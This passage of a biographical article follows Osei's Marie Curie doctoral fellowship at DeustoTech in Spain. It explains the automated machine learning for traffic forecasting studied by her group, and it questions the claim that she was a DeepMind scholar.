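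The University of Deusto chose 19 doctoral candidates from 191 applicants in two rounds, according to *6i-DIRS*, the final report on CORDIS, the EU's research database. The fellows developed their own projects within existing research teams, and the university's ethics committee reviewed every project. The university lists ten fellows as starting between October 2020 and February 2021, and nine, including Osei, between October and December 2021. Other fellows studied subjects as different as art fairs, metal forming and classroom dialogue in Ghana.

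Osei worked at DeustoTech on a project titled "Fostering data-driven decision making in transportation through Automatic Machine Learning". A Basque research portal lists her in the University of Deusto's Deusto Smart Mobility group, which works on traffic prediction, delivery routes and positioning systems.

She probably got the post through an advertisement that Masegosa Arredondo sent to a research mailing list in February 2021 (*MARIE S. CURIE PhD positions at University of Deusto*). It offered a 6i-DIRS doctorate at DeustoTech on artificial intelligence for transport, with a final deadline of 5 March. Osei's is the only transport project among the nine that began that autumn.

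The job was a three-year contract paying about €32,508 a year before tax, with allowances for moving, training and conferences, and at least three months at a leading institution abroad. Applicants needed a master's degree in computer science or a related field, and the advertisement listed applied mathematics as a suitable background. The EU's mobility rule excluded anyone who had spent more than 12 of the previous 36 months in Spain. Applicants first sent a CV and two references to the supervisors, who helped those they chose write a research proposal for the main competition. If Osei was hired this way, the supervisors helped shape her project from the start.

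### Who supervised Osei?

The supervisors named in the advertisement are Antonio D. Masegosa, who leads the Smart Mobility group, and Andrés R. Masegosa, then at the University of Almería. They probably supervised Osei, but no source confirms it. In his biography on the University of Deusto's website, Antonio Masegosa mentions supervising one doctoral thesis but doesn't name the student.

The same page does show that they worked on the same projects. It includes Osei in three teams that list Masegosa first:

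- a Spanish government project on artificial intelligence for sustainable transport, from June 2020 to May 2023
- the Smart Mobility group's grant from the Basque government, from January 2022 to December 2025
- RENAISSANCE, another Spanish government project, from September 2023 to August 2026

Of the three projects, *RENAISSANCE* is the closest match to her doctorate. One of its aims is to predict traffic using automated machine learning and deep learning, with less need for experts to build each model. Its other aims are to understand how people use new forms of transport, such as shared scooters, and to plan deliveries in which companies cooperate. Osei's tasks in each project are unknown.

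### Automated machine learning for traffic

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that chooses and tunes the steps of a machine learning system with little human work. Suppose a city has a year of readings from road sensors and wants to predict whether a road will be clear, busy or jammed 15 minutes from now. Someone has to decide how to fill the gaps left by broken sensors, which measurements to keep, what type of model to train and how to adjust its settings. A complete set of these choices is called a pipeline.

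The best pipeline for a motorway with sensors may do badly on city streets where the data come from GPS. Specialists therefore try many pipelines on each new data set. They train each one on part of the data and measure its error on another part, the validation data. If *P* is the set of possible pipelines and *E*(*p*) is the validation error of pipeline *p*, the task is to find

*p*\* = the *p* in *P* with the lowest *E*(*p*)

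This is slow to do. Five ways of cleaning the data, ten types of model and 20 settings for each type make 1,000 pipelines. Testing them all at a minute each takes almost 17 hours, and real searches involve far more settings.

Researchers at Deusto had worked on this problem before Osei arrived. Juan S. Angarita-Zapata defended a thesis there, *Automated machine learning to support model selection in supervised traffic forecasting*, on 25 November 2020. The supervisors were Antonio Masegosa and Isaac Triguero, of the University of Granada. Angarita-Zapata argued that general AutoML tools had weaknesses that could hurt their performance on traffic data, and proposed a different method. The three later published a version of it. Osei was not an author of either work.

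*AutoEn* (Angarita-Zapata, Masegosa and Triguero, 2023) compares its method with two established tools, Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn. Auto-WEKA tries pipelines one after another, using the results so far to choose the next. Auto-sklearn gets a better starting point by looking up which pipelines did well on data sets with similar statistics, such as the number of rows and categories. It then searches from there and combines the best pipelines it finds.

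Both approaches can go wrong on traffic data. A long search may overfit, choosing a pipeline that suits the validation data by luck but does poorly on new data. A short search may test too few pipelines, especially when the data set is large and each test is slow. Auto-sklearn's first guess can also be poor, because a few statistics may not capture what is unusual about traffic.

AutoEn avoids the search by keeping a fixed collection of ready-made pipelines. It trains all of them on each new data set and ranks them by validation error. If time is short, it can first run them on a small sample and keep only the fastest. It then combines pipelines into an ensemble, starting with the best one and repeatedly adding whichever most improves the combined predictions.

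A team can beat its best member because different pipelines make different mistakes. Imagine three pipelines that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, and that vote on whether the road will be jammed. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The vote is therefore right almost 90% of the time. Real pipelines learn from the same data and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. This is why Angarita-Zapata and colleagues wanted accurate pipelines of different kinds.

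They found that AutoEn could match or beat the two established tools, both on traffic problems and on a general set of tests. Users also don't have to set a search time in advance. The method can still overfit, since it uses the same validation data to rank the pipelines and to combine them, but a fixed collection is less likely than an open-ended search to produce pipelines that score well by chance.

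Osei's title suggests that she was continuing this research, perhaps beyond traffic forecasting, since "decision making in transportation" could cover much else. The group had already tried AutoML on road safety. In a 2021 study listed in the University of Deusto's *Subject areas*, Angarita-Zapata and two colleagues used it to predict the severity of crashes in three Colombian cities. Osei's data, methods and findings are not documented.

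### Publications from the doctorate

No paper from Osei's doctorate has been identified. For 6i-DIRS, CORDIS lists many publications by other fellows but none by her. Ubaid Ullah, who started two weeks after Osei, has four on quantum machine learning in medicine. Osei also doesn't appear in the Smart Mobility group's journal articles or in its conference papers, which the University of Deusto lists up to December 2025.

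These lists are incomplete. The group's page leaves out at least two journal articles that its leader, Masegosa, co-wrote in 2024. One possible lead is an article in the journal *IEEE Access*, where the group often publishes, that the publication index Rankless credits to Osei. Rankless also includes Spain among the countries of her collaborators, but it doesn't show the article's title, and the main topics it gives for her are in language and speech. The article may have nothing to do with transport, or it may not be hers, since such indexes sometimes confuse people with similar names.

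Her OpenML profile is no help either, as it shows no uploaded data sets or experiments.

### The DeepMind label

People sometimes call Osei a DeepMind scholar. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, has funded scholarships since 2017 for graduate students from groups with few members in the field. It pays the universities, which run the applications and choose the recipients, according to Google DeepMind's *Education*. Imperial College London, for example, has received this funding for master's and doctoral students since 2019 and offered two of the master's scholarships for October 2024, according to Imperial College London's *DeepMind scholarships*.

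The scholarships usually cover tuition, living costs, equipment and a conference, starting when the student enters the course. Students can also have a DeepMind employee as a mentor for up to a year, though the mentor doesn't supervise their research. A DeepMind scholarship should therefore be tied to a university and a starting year, but neither is on record for Osei.

Osei's known places of study don't fit a DeepMind scholarship either. Around 2023, DeepMind listed 13 countries where its scholarships were available, including South Africa, Uganda and the United Kingdom but not Ghana, Cameroon or Spain. The list doesn't rule out an earlier award, because the partner universities may have changed. Her EU funding also doesn't rule one out, because DeepMind sometimes adds to a student's existing funding.

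Her staff profile at the University of Deusto is better evidence. It calls her a "COFUND Marie Sklodowska-Curie Fellow", after the EU scheme behind 6i-DIRS, and also mentions the Mastercard Foundation, Google and Facebook. A profile that lists this many funders would probably include a DeepMind scholarship, so the "DeepMind scholar" label is unconfirmed and probably a mistake.

The description of Osei as a DeepMind scholar most likely comes from Google's sponsorship of AMMI, her master's programme in Ghana, since Google owns DeepMind. A later AIMS programme could have added to the confusion. From September 2023, DeepMind funded 40 students a year at AIMS South Africa, and AIMS's *Google DeepMind scholars* uses that title for them. By then Osei had left AIMS and was two years into her fellowship in Spain. DeepMind also supports Black in AI, Women in Machine Learning and the Deep Learning Indaba,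 where Osei helped organize events. These explanations are all guesses.

### Thesis and latest known position

Deusto's list of fellows dates Osei's fellowship from 1 October 2021 to 12 August 2025 and includes no thesis defence for her. But a copy of the list from January 2025 already included the August end date, so that date was planned. The latest defence on the list took place on 10 January 2025, so the list can't show whether she defended her thesis later.

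Only seven of the 19 fellows had a defence listed at that point, including two of the eight who started in October 2021. A doctorate can take much longer than the funding lasts. One fellow from Deusto's previous programme, whose fellowship ended in September 2020, defended in November 2024.

Osei's end date is the latest on the list, more than ten months past the advertised three years. Most who started with her also stayed longer than three years. Deusto first planned to close 6i-DIRS in February 2025 but kept it open until September, which made her later end date possible. The list doesn't include a reason for the extra time.

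RENAISSANCE runs until August 2026, but that date applies to the whole project and doesn't show that Osei was still at Deusto then. She is also listed on the team of a project that began 16 months before she arrived.

Her last documented position is doctoral fellow and research assistant at DeustoTech, with an end date of 12 August 2025. The staff profile lists her as a current research assistant and PhD student, but it is undated and may be old. There is no record of a later job or a completed thesis.
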